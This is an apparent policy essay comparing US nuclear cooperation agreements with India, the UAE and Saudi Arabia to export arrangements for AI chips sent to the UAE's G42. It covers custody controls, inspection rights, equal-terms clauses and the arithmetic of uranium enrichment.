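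India finally changed the law in December 2025. The SHANTI Act ends the automatic liability of suppliers, who now generally pay only if they accepted liability in a contract. It also lets private companies build and run reactors. The government issued draft rules in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *India's Electricity Sector Quarterly Round-Up July-September 2026* (2026). In late October, the Indian law firm King, Stubb & Kasiva wrote in *Small Modular Reactors In India* (2026) that projects still depended on implementing rules and official approvals.

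The liability law may not have been the only obstacle. CSIS reports that recent Indian auctions for solar power with storage produced prices of 3.1 to 3.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 6 rupees for nuclear power. India also has an alternative in its home-designed 700-megawatt reactors, the fourth of which its regulator cleared to start up in November 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *AERB Clears Key Milestone For Rajasthan's Indigenous 700 MW Nuclear Reactor* (2026).

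Other countries' reactor exporters gained little more. Jiji Press reports in *Little Progress Seen in Japan's Nuclear Plant Exports to India* that Japan has made no concrete progress on plant exports since signing a nuclear treaty with India in 2016. Tongia, in *Nuclear ecosystem's big risk is safe fuel supply, not finance*, names Russia as the notable exception, but Russia's work at the Kudankulam plant began before the American deal. Foreign suppliers did sell uranium to India. By 2012 the French company Areva had delivered 300 tonnes, and Kazakhstan was supplying more.

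### Lessons for compute deals

The United States gave up its main source of leverage at the start. Once the waiver had passed, India could buy from anyone in the Suppliers Group, and Washington had little left to offer in return for a better liability law. A supplier of AI chips is better placed as long as it doesn't grant open-ended access first, because it can release the chips in batches and hold back the next batch until the buyer has done what it promised.

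When Emirati officials lobbied the White House in 2026 for easier access to chips, they pointed to the trade benefits India had gained after 2016, according to a person familiar with the talks cited by Hindustan Times. They were citing India's later trade status, not the nuclear waiver itself, but the case shows how a country can use another partner's special treatment as the starting point for its own negotiations.

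The UAE got its change much more easily, through a single Commerce Department regulation. India's exception took three years, two acts of Congress and the consent of 45 governments, and it came with a published list of nuclear plants.

A compute deal could borrow the separation plan more directly. Washington used a list of sites again in its 2026 nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, where extra inspections apply only at "covered sites" that take part in the cooperation. The method suits reactors because officials can list each one by name, such as Rajasthan 3, and inspectors can then account for the fuel entering and leaving it.

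A government could just as easily list its civil data centres, with the address, owner and number of chips for each. It could accept American chips only at those sites and keep its military computers elsewhere. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were at the listed sites.

Inspectors would learn much less about the work done on a civil cluster, because an army can rent time on it, directly or through a contractor, and copy the weights of a model trained there to a military network. Plutonium can also leave a civil reactor, but inspectors can measure it and track it under safeguards. Substitution is a problem with chips too, because a government that fills its civil data centres with American chips can give its army the chips it gets from elsewhere.

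So civil and military clusters can appear on separate lists, but the lists would separate machines more reliably than uses. A rule about customers would come closer to keeping civil and military use apart. An American cloud company could refuse military accounts at a listed site and keep records for inspectors, who would need access to those records as well as the building.

The July 2026 rule for the UAE approves recipients instead of sites, without either kind of separation. The approved recipients include the Emirati armed forces, whereas India's closed military reactors may not receive foreign fuel.

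## The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium, and its promises about AI chips

India kept its enrichment plants closed to inspectors. A year later, the UAE promised the United States that it would not have any enrichment plants.

The UAE gave up a capability when it promised not to enrich uranium. Under its promises about AI chips, it keeps the capability but must guard it. Emirati officials use the phrase "gold standard" for both, but the two are very different to check. An inspector who finds a centrifuge hall in Abu Dhabi has found a violation, but finding 30,000 chips there doesn't show one, because the United States agreed to send them.

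### The 2009 agreement

The UAE first made its nuclear promise in a 2008 policy paper, in which it renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing and said it would buy its fuel abroad. It repeated this in a nonbinding memorandum with the United States that April. The Bush administration signed a 123 agreement with the UAE on 15 January 2009, five days before leaving office. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban, according to a memo to President Obama that Congress printed with the final text in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). They signed the new version on 21 May, and it took effect on 17 December.

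Article 7 bars the UAE from possessing "sensitive nuclear facilities" on its territory, or doing anything there related to enrichment or reprocessing. Sensitive nuclear facilities are plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel, produce heavy water or make fuel containing plutonium. The ban applies whether the technology is American, Russian or Emirati, unlike the usual requirement for American consent. No earlier American agreement had contained a similar ban.

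The UAE kept its legal right to enrich uranium but promised not to use it at home. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards, as the Arms Control Association notes in discussing Saudi Arabia, and Article 12 of the cooperation agreement preserves both countries' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The UAE can still pay foreign plants to enrich its fuel.

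The UAE's own Federal Law 6 of 2009 also prohibits enrichment and reprocessing and sets up a nuclear regulator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. The UAE could repeal that law by itself, but it needs American consent to change the agreement. The agreement runs for 30 years, but Article 7 continues after that for as long as American-supplied items remain in the country or under its control, unless both governments agree that the items no longer have any relevant nuclear use.

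The agreement also tightened inspection. The UAE had a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most of the detailed IAEA safeguards in countries with almost no nuclear material. Before the United States licensed any exports, the UAE had to end that arrangement and bring an Additional Protocol into force, another first for an American agreement. The Additional Protocol took effect on 20 December 2010. If the IAEA stops applying safeguards, the two governments must arrange a replacement. Until they do, the United States has the right to examine plant designs, require records and send its own inspectors.

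If the UAE materially violates the ban, the United States can stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and demand the return of what it supplied, for which it must pay fair market value. If the violation was accidental and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give the UAE time to do so. This exception makes a country more likely to accept a severe penalty, because a bookkeeping error won't trigger it.

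### Why Abu Dhabi agreed, and why only Taiwan followed

The UAE gave up little at the time by accepting the ban. The American proliferation assessment found that the country had no fuel plants and "virtually no indigenous science and technology base" in the nuclear field. The UAE wanted electricity, because Emirati officials expected to need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16 gigawatts at the time of the forecast, and thought their available gas would fall short.

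The UAE also had a reputation to repair. Until 2004 it had been a transit point for Pakistan's purchases of parts for nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Institute (2009). The institute also doubted that such an oil-rich country needed nuclear power. In Congress, critics of the deal worried more about sensitive goods passing through Emirati ports to Iran. Members introduced a bill that would have held up the agreement until the President certified that the UAE had strengthened its export controls. A ban on enrichment did not address smuggling, but it made the nuclear programme itself much easier to defend. In testimony published by the Acronym Institute, Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state who presented the agreement to Congress, said the UAE had made a "principled decision" to follow the highest non-proliferation standards.

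In return, the United States promised to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. It also agreed in advance that the UAE could send spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, though any recovered plutonium can't go back to the UAE without further consent. That permission eased the main practical difficulty of giving up reprocessing, which is what to do with the spent fuel.

The UAE then bought its reactors from South Korea. The Korean-led consortium included American partners, and American companies received contracts worth more than $2.75 billion, according to the UAE Embassy's *The “Gold Standard” UAE-US Partnership for Secure Nuclear Energy* (2025). The four reactors, at Barakah, now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity, so the UAE got the benefit it wanted from nuclear power without enriching uranium.

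Washington hoped that other countries would copy the agreement, but few have. According to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), only the agreements with the UAE and Taiwan contain legally binding commitments against enrichment, while Mexico and Vietnam made political commitments to buy their fuel on the international market. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* points out that Vietnam's commitment is in the non-binding preamble to its agreement. The binding text bars Vietnam only from enriching material it receives under the agreement.

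Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, and American pressure had already ended its secret nuclear weapons research in the 1970s and 1980s. When it accepted a ban on enrichment in an agreement that took effect in 2014, it was probably confirming a limit it could not have escaped anyway. Most other countries have more choice. They can buy reactors from Russia, China, France or South Korea, and many regard a permanent ban as unfair when the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows them to enrich uranium. Few were as keen as the UAE to reassure Washington or had as little to give up.

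### What the UAE and G42 promised about chips

The main promises about chips grew out of Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 and the accompanying Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud company, Core42, said in 2026 that the UAE had signed this agreement and that it led to the design of a "regulated technology environment", according to The National. His wording suggests a promise by the state, but Chavez treats the agreement as one between companies. A contract with Microsoft would not bind the Emirati government the way Article 7 does.

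The regulated technology environment is a set of security rules and systems for the data centres where G42 keeps American chips. Al Kaissi divides it into a physical part, which deals with the risk that someone diverts the chips, and a "logical" part, which controls who can use them. G42 lists four groups of controls:

- Limits on physical entry and on computer access.
- Screening of staff, and strict rules on who may do what.
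- Continuous monitoring, with logs.
- Separation of the controlled systems from others.

G42 says these controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures. That is a weaker claim than passing an audit against the catalogue. When the Commerce Department licensed chips for G42 in November 2025, the company said in a press release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that the environment had been "approved under" the department's guidelines.

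In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent" to go further by verifying where the chips are, tracking their use cryptographically, and maintaining what it calls a "common operating picture" of their location, control and authorised use. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters. He also called the plan a pilot "on a voluntary basis", according to Combs (2026), *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

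The UAE government's newest commitment is broader and vaguer. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for AI. The signatories set out which technologies they consider sensitive and call protecting them a shared endeavour, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The article mentions no inspections or penalties.

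### Who calls it a gold standard

After the July 2026 rule gave G42 licence-free access to chips, some commentators suggested that the company would relax its security. Al Kaissi replied that this made "no sense". He defended the environment and attributed the phrase "gold standard" to the State Department.

The attribution is accurate, but the State Department did not coin the phrase. In April 2026 American and Emirati officials held the first meeting of their AI working group, which Helberg chaired with the UAE's investment minister. An official account of the meeting, quoted by The National (2026), describes G42's environment as one "which both sides regard as a gold-standard framework for managing sensitive technologies". G42 had already used the phrase in October 2025, when a spokesperson cited its "gold-standard" security while the company was still waiting for chip licences, according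 to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The following month the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in an embassy statement that the UAE and the United States were setting a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access.

So the State Department endorsed a description that the company and the embassy were already using. The embassy had good reason to like it, since it had long promoted the nuclear agreement under the same name. The phrase has a definite meaning for nuclear agreements. Anyone can read a 123 agreement to see whether it bans enrichment and reprocessing, but nobody has published a comparable test for a data centre.

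### The two sets of promises compared

| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | AI chip commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What the UAE gives up | Enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production and plutonium fuel plants | No AI activity |
| Who made the promise | The UAE government | Mainly G42, partly in its agreement with Microsoft |
| What it covers | The whole territory, whoever supplied the technology | American chips in G42's controlled environment |
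| Who checks | IAEA inspectors, or American ones if the IAEA stops | G42, which plans to share information with American officials |
| Remedy | Stop supplies, end the agreement, demand the goods back | Commerce can end G42's special access; no published right to recover chips |
| Duration | 30 years, and longer while supplied items remain | Set by contract or company policy; licence-free access to 6 April 2027 unless renewed |

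The biggest difference is in the first row. Article 7 prohibits an activity that a power programme does not need, whereas G42's controls allow an authorised user to use the chips for any purpose.

The checks differ for a related reason. The nuclear agreement requires the UAE to account for its material to an outside agency, while under the chip arrangements G42 runs the monitoring and keeps the logs itself. American officials may see much of this information, but that depends on what G42 has agreed to show them. The common operating picture was still a plan when Helberg praised it.

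Custody can also fail even when the custodian acts in good faith. If the UAE does not build an enrichment plant, no thief or foreign army can make it break its promise, but chips and model weights need protection every day. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in one of them, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The strikes destroyed computing power rather than diverting it, but they showed that even the best access controls do little to protect chips from a missile. An operator recovering servers from a damaged building may also struggle to account for every chip.

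### Is custody enough?

The UAE could give up enrichment and still have electricity, because other countries sell reactor fuel. But it wants chips to train and run AI models, so a ban on either would take away much of what it is paying for. The argument for custody is that the deal should instead control where the chips are kept and who can use them. In its favor, large clusters are hard to move, and G42 had removed Chinese equipment to reassure Washington.

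G42 also has a commercial reason to keep its promises. It needs new chips every few years, and one proven diversion to China could end its supply. Al Kaissi said that Core42 would keep the controls it had designed with the US government and Microsoft, even though it no longer needed licences. Al Otaiba said the UAE was "not hedging" in its choice of American technology, and Helberg told Congress that the country had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China.

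These are good arguments about theft and smuggling. Critics have a stronger case on how well the controls would withstand a foreign intelligence service, and on what authorised users do. CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre, where company representatives told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* questions whether commercial security in either country will be sufficient against hackers working for a state. Such security may be adequate for a bank but not for model weights that a foreign government badly wants to steal.

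Access controls do not settle which uses are acceptable either. They can show that an approved customer logged in, but that customer may do work that Washington would dislike, so it matters who runs G42. Its controlling figure is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to Hindustan Times. If the Emirati security services wanted computing power for a sensitive project, the official responsible for national security would also control the company that guards the chips. This doesn't show that he would misuse them, but an outside inspector would be more convincing than the company's own logs.

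The remedy depends on how willing the United States is to act. Days before President Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Democrats have called this a major conflict of interest, and the White House has denied any conflict. Either way, a penalty the executive branch can waive privately is less credible when the official on the other side is a business partner of the President's family.

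In the New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, Hannan Hussain suggests making chip trackers part of the rules between the two countries and adjusting future shipments to the number of suspected diversions. This would make custody more enforceable, because the UAE would know in advance that losing chips meant receiving fewer. The penalty would suit physical diversion well, since missing chips can be counted, but it would do much less about a customer who misuses chips without moving them.

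On present evidence, custody is a reasonable safeguard against smuggling if someone outside G42 verifies it, but when the worry is a particular use of the chips, it is a poor substitute for a promise to forgo that use.

### The equal-terms clause after the Saudi agreement

When the UAE gave up enrichment, it risked a neighbour later getting a better deal. To address this, the United States confirms in the Agreed Minute, an annex that forms part of the 2009 agreement, that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those in any nuclear cooperation agreement it has with another Middle Eastern country that has no nuclear weapons. Egypt's 1981 agreement has a similar clause.

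The clause commits the United States to treat the UAE no worse than its neighbours, but not to hold those neighbours to a ban on enrichment. The Congressional Research Service went further than the text in 2010 when it read the clause as setting minimum standards for later agreements in the region. If a neighbour got better terms, the United States could restore equality by relaxing the UAE's, so the clause could help to lower the regional standard.

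The clause became important in July 2026, when the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that reportedly could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the kingdom could pursue enrichment after ten years even if American and Saudi experts conclude that it isn't worthwhile. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says the Saudi agreement does not require an Additional Protocol, which the UAE had to bring into force before it could receive American exports. If those terms take effect, the UAE will have a strong case that its own are less favourable.

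Even so, the UAE could not simply start enriching. The clause entitles it to ask for full details of the better terms, as far as American law and the other agreement allow, and then to consult about "the possibility of amending" its own agreement. Any amendment needs the consent of both governments and a new American proliferation assessment, and Article 7 stays in force until then. An Emirati lawyer might argue that "shall be" makes equality a firm duty, which the United States breaks by refusing to amend. But the right to terminate the agreement for a violation covers only its core articles, on matters such as storage, enrichment and safeguards, and other disputes go to negotiation or other peaceful means. The UAE therefore has a strong claim to consultations, but only a weak one to any particular result.

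The UAE does not appear to have asked for that conversation yet, and it may prefer not to. It has working reactors and foreign fuel. Its reputation for restraint also helps it in Washington, and asking for permission to enrich would damage that reputation while G42's access to chips is still up for renewal. The embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* now presents the chip arrangements as a "Gold Standard" too. The UAE might reconsider if Saudi Arabia built an enrichment plant, particularly after a war in which the UAE fought Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute already thinks the Saudi deal puts in doubt how long other countries will keep their promises not to enrich.

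No published chip arrangement contains an equal-terms clause. The UAE currently has little need for one, because it has broader access to American chips than any of its Gulf neighbours. In a future compute deal, such a clause could make strict conditions easier for the first buyer to accept. The nuclear clause does not specify what happens if consultations fail, and a buyer giving up something more valuable than a hypothetical enrichment plant would probably want the deal to specify this.

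## Saudi Arabia's refusal to give up enrichment

Saudi Arabia also wanted American reactors, but for more than a decade it refused to promise, as the UAE had, to give up enrichment and reprocessing. American negotiators demanded that promise and also asked Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands in late 2025, and in July 2026 it signed a 123 agreement that could lead to an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia.

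### More than a decade of talks

The Saudi government's main argument was its legal right to enrich uranium under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it insisted on keeping in full, according to *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, an explainer from the American advocacy group J Street. The kingdom also had industrial plans. In 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said it would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and make fuel for export and its own use.

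The industrial case for Saudi enrichment looks weak. Saudi Arabia has no power reactor yet, and the UAE runs four without enriching uranium. A joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, cited by the Arms Control Association, reported that Saudi uranium ore would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

Saudi statements about nuclear weapons gave Washington a particular reason to hold out. In March 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that his country did not want a nuclear bomb, but that if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". In September 2023 he said that if Iran got one, "we have to get one", according to the Arms Control Association. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations, but a buyer that says it would seek a weapon under certain conditions gives its supplier good reason to ask for more inspection than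 usual.

Saudi Arabia had been slow to accept even ordinary inspection. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since January 2009, according to the IAEA, but the country also had a Small Quantities Protocol, which it rescinded only in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The UAE had to end its own protocol before it could receive American exports.

Both American parties supported the tougher conditions. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and bring an Additional Protocol into force. The bill did not pass, and Congress settled for the weaker 2020 rule, which requires the President to report and wait if a partner has no Protocol. The Biden administration's plan still included the Protocol, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal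 with Saudi Arabia*. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the administration also wanted the kingdom to normalise relations with Israel first.

The deadlock ended on November 18, 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Prince Abdulaziz declared the negotiations complete (U.S. Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Secretary and Saudi Arabia's Energy Minister Announce Deal*, 2025). Wright told Fox News the next day that there was "no enrichment" in the deal. Later that month, the administration sent Congress the report that the 2020 rule requires.

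After the November announcement, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jim Risch, and its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, both said any agreement should meet the gold standard. By July 2026, Risch was saying the deal would benefit both countries. Rubio, by then Secretary of State, co-signed the memorandum accompanying the agreement, which contained neither of the conditions in his own bill.

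### What the text provides

Wright signed the agreement on 20 July and Prince Abdulaziz on 22 July. The administration sent it to Congress on 24 August, and Congress printed it as House Document 119-191. As the Arms Control Association sets out the terms, enrichment would come in stages:

1. The two governments carry out a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study, which begins once the agreement takes effect. It covers the technical options, the proliferation risks and the IAEA's ability to apply safeguards.
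2. After the study, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing".
3. A Saudi plant that uses American technology may enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent uranium-235.
4. After a second study, the limit can rise to 20 percent.

The second limit matters more than it may seem. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, and at 20 percent only four, so a plant that reaches 20 percent has already done most of the work needed to reach 90 percent, which counts as weapons grade.

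The United States has not promised Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant and can still refuse one after the study. President Trump has denied that the deal allows enrichment (Dalton, 2026, *US Signs Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*). He is right that signing the deal did not authorise enrichment, but the deal includes a procedure for authorising it later.

The two governments signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA would carry out. The IAEA's board must approve the bilateral agreement before any joint nuclear work begins. All enrichment, reprocessing, fuel-making and related research under the 123 agreement must take place at "covered sites". Saudi Arabia has 180 days to list these sites, describe what each building contains, report nuclear imports from the United States and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. It must update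 the information every year. Inspectors can enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and take environmental samples.

Saudi Arabia also agrees to work with "Qualified Suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. A company qualifies if it holds or has applied for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence, or if it has funding or operating approval from the Energy Department. The definition favours American companies, but the two governments can add others by written agreement. The agreement leaves unclear what happens to the bids the kingdom had already sought from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies for its first two reactors.

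### What only the press has reported

Two side letters on how to carry out the agreement remain classified. In their memorandum, Rubio and Wright disclosed that the letters exist, but most of what outsiders believe about the contents comes from press reports.

According to those reports, the United States would build and run any enrichment plant as a "black box", with American contractors operating the centrifuges and Saudi staff kept away from the technology. If the study does not support such a plant, Saudi Arabia would have to wait the ten years reported by The Wall Street Journal before it could enrich uranium by itself or with another supplier. One letter reportedly gives American suppliers some form of exclusivity.

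If Saudi Arabia has agreed to wait ten years before enriching, as reported, it has made a concession, because it could legally start now. But the concession would expire, and the Arms Control Association presumes that a later Saudi programme would fall outside the bilateral safeguards unless its new supplier insisted on similar ones.

In September, senators of both parties asked the administration to declassify the letters, but it declined. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat who leads the opposition to the agreement, has read them and says there is "no reason they should be secret", according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

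### An undeclared workshop

The bilateral agreement gives inspectors good access where Americans are involved. It would be less effective if Saudi Arabia, without American help, secretly opened a workshop to make centrifuge parts on an industrial estate outside Riyadh, with no uranium in the building.

| Place | Comprehensive safeguards | What the bilateral agreement adds | What an Additional Protocol would add |
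|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant built with American help | Inspection of its nuclear material | Short-notice visits and environmental samples | Short-notice visits to every facility on the site |
| Declared enrichment plant that Saudi Arabia builds alone | Inspection of its nuclear material | Nothing | Short-notice visits to every facility on the site |
| Uranium mine that Saudi Arabia runs alone | No inspection, because ore does not count as nuclear material | Apparently nothing | Information and access |
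| Secret centrifuge workshop with no uranium | No routine inspection | Talks with the IAEA, if inspectors raise a question | A duty to declare it, and access if inspectors suspect it exists |

Under an Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia would have to declare the workshop. If it did not, inspectors who noticed an odd pattern of imports could ask to visit the building. They would still need some clue that the workshop existed, so the Protocol would make finding it more likely but not certain.

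The bilateral agreement does not appear to give them that access. If a visit to a covered site fails to answer an IAEA question, the two governments promise to "immediately consult" with the agency on how to resolve it. Saudi Arabia therefore has to discuss the workshop but apparently does not have to open it to inspection. If the kingdom refused access, the United States could threaten to stop supplies, but it would then be relying on its own intelligence and would have to be willing to lose a customer.

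The administration's unclassified proliferation assessment mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. Saudi Arabia declined to comment on them, and it denied other reports that it had worked with China on a plant to process uranium ore. These reports don't prove a violation, but an Additional Protocol would give the IAEA a better way to settle such questions.

### The 2011 rule on selling enrichment technology

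Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines for sales of enrichment technology have required the buyer to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia meets this requirement, which excluded India, but the buyer should also have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force.

The guidelines allow an alternative to the Protocol. "Pending this", a buyer may be "implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional system of accounting for nuclear material, if the IAEA's board has approved the agreements. An American lawyer could argue that the Saudi bilateral agreement qualifies, since the IAEA would carry it out and the board must approve it. But "pending" implies that the buyer is working toward a Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not committed to one. The unclassified assessment does not address the guidelines. They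 are not legally binding in any case, so a supplier that reads them loosely would face no penalty, but it could lose reputation and influence over other suppliers.

### Why defenders want the agreement

Supporters point out that Saudi Arabia was never going to accept a permanent ban on enrichment. If it builds a nuclear programme anyway, they would rather have Americans involved. Katie Tubb made an early version of this argument in *Navigating the Rough Terrain of a U.S.–Saudi Arabia Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement* (2018), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. She saw a chance to shape the Saudi programme from the outset and to tie the kingdom to shared non-proliferation aims for decades. Rubio adds that the deal keeps China and Russia from building the programme instead.

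On this view, the agreement gives up little. It contains every term that the Atomic Energy Act requires, and the administration says in its assessment that Saudi Arabia has repeatedly reaffirmed its commitment to peaceful nuclear energy. Enrichment would require another American decision. A black-box plant, if it worked, would give the kingdom enriched fuel without the knowledge to make more centrifuges. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes relaxing the standards, the administration told Congress in November 2025 that the bilateral safeguards and the placing of American industry at the core of the programme would together provide enough verification.

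The defenders' strongest support comes from Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, which would carry out the inspections. He has said that the inspection provisions are satisfactory even without the Protocol. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, calls comparisons with Iran "a false equivalency" because he thinks Iran is determined to build a weapon and expects inspectors to notice if Saudi Arabia tried to build one.

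The 30-year agreement could also lead to the construction of AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, which would benefit their designer, Westinghouse, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

### Why critics oppose it

Critics object most to the combination of enrichment and weaker inspection. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a black box. Its agreement with South Korea allows enrichment below 20 percent if both sides consent, but the South Korean programme now under negotiation would not use American technology. Agreements without the Additional Protocol are also rare. The main exceptions are those with India, Argentina and Brazil, and the last two countries already had a system for checking each other's nuclear material. Alexander Bollfrass of the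 International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in the Altoona Mirror (2026), criticised the Saudi deal as "a revolutionary new approach".

They also doubt that the arrangement would keep the enrichment technology secret from Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials could learn about it during the joint study, when their nuclear regulator asks for information, or while preparing declarations for the IAEA. If relations broke down, the kingdom could seize the plant. Attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement on Saudi infrastructure also raise the question of how to protect the plant.

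The agreement could also complicate nonproliferation efforts with other countries. Trump has suggested he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, which Iran may find harder to accept if its main regional rival could receive enrichment technology after two years. It will also be harder to press Iran to accept an Additional Protocol. Other suppliers may offer their own partners similar exceptions.

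The commercial benefits are less certain than supporters suggest. If Saudi Arabia makes its own fuel, American companies could lose the fuel contracts that usually follow a reactor sale. The United States itself lacks enough enrichment capacity, and its law will bar imports of Russian reactor fuel after 2028. Democrats have also questioned whether the Trump family stands to gain from Saudi nuclear contracts. The White House has long denied any conflict between its policies and the family's business.

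The defenders' case is persuasive on enrichment, where Washington has so far committed only to a study, but much weaker on the Protocol. The Protocol would not stop Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium, and 144 states have ratified one. A government that wanted to keep a weapons option would give up much more by accepting it than one that plans only a civil programme, which would lose some privacy. Grossi's approval shows that his inspectors can work with the bilateral agreement, but it does not extend their access beyond the covered sites.

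### Where the agreement stands

In early December 2026 the agreement had not yet taken effect. Senators Merkley and Markey had introduced a resolution to block it on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026), and congressional aides expected a close Senate vote within days. The agreement could take effect after 14 December unless both chambers passed the resolution, which Trump could veto. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicted that the agreement would enter into force that month. It also warned that the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, could make the agreement difficult to carry out.

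Trump created another obstacle the day after announcing the deal, when he said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, and Saudi Arabia wants a clear path to a Palestinian state before it joins. Merkley also said that the two governments had not yet exchanged some of the documents needed to bring the agreement into force.

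The main lesson for compute deals is that a supplier can bargain away a condition before any technology changes. Saudi Arabia kept refusing the enrichment ban and the Additional Protocol, and in 2025 an administration that wanted the deal stopped asking for them, although no advance in centrifuges or inspection had made either obsolete. The nine terms in the Atomic Energy Act survived because the President cannot waive any of them without a vote in Congress. The enrichment ban was only a policy, and the 2020 rule let the President leave out the Protocol if he explained why. Nearly all the conditions on AI chips are similarly easy to drop because no statute requires them. A buyer with enough money and patience may outlast them, so if Congress considers a condition essential, it should write it into law before negotiations start.

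## Which AI activity, if any, corresponds to uranium enrichment

To write a condition on AI chips into law, Congress would have to name what the buyer gives up. In the strictest nuclear agreements, the buyer gives up enrichment and reprocessing. For AI, the usual proposal is that the buyer give up training very large models. Training is probably the closest match to enrichment, but the match is loose, and a limit on training would be hard to draft.

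### What makes enrichment worth singling out

Enrichment has four features that make it a good thing to ask a buyer to give up:

- A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work towards bomb material.
- Few buyers need to enrich uranium themselves, because other countries sell the fuel.
- Enrichment happens in its own plant, so a country can run reactors without it.
- The plant is easy to hide. Centrifuges fit in small or underground sites, and the Arms Control Association cites Iran and North Korea to show how hard they can be to find.

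Simple arithmetic shows how short the step from reactor fuel to bomb material is. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which count the effort of sorting uranium atoms. They start from a value function:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x) / x)

Here x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. The function is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material gets purer in either direction. The work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it:

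SWU = P · V(product) + W · V(tails) − F · V(feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, of tails (the depleted uranium left over) and of feed. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the plant leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, one kilogram of fuel at 5 percent takes 11.4 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 10.4 kilograms of tails, because the uranium-235 that enters must equal the uranium-235 that leaves. The work is 2.65 + 60.23 − 55.68, or about 7.2 SWU. The kilogram of fuel contains 50 grams of uranium-235, so the work comes to about 144 SWU per kilogram of uranium-235.

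| Enrichment | Natural uranium per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | SWU per kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 kg | 7.2 | 144 | 67% |
| 20% | 47.9 kg | 38.3 | 192 | 89% |
| 90% | 218.2 kg | 192.9 | 214 | 100% |

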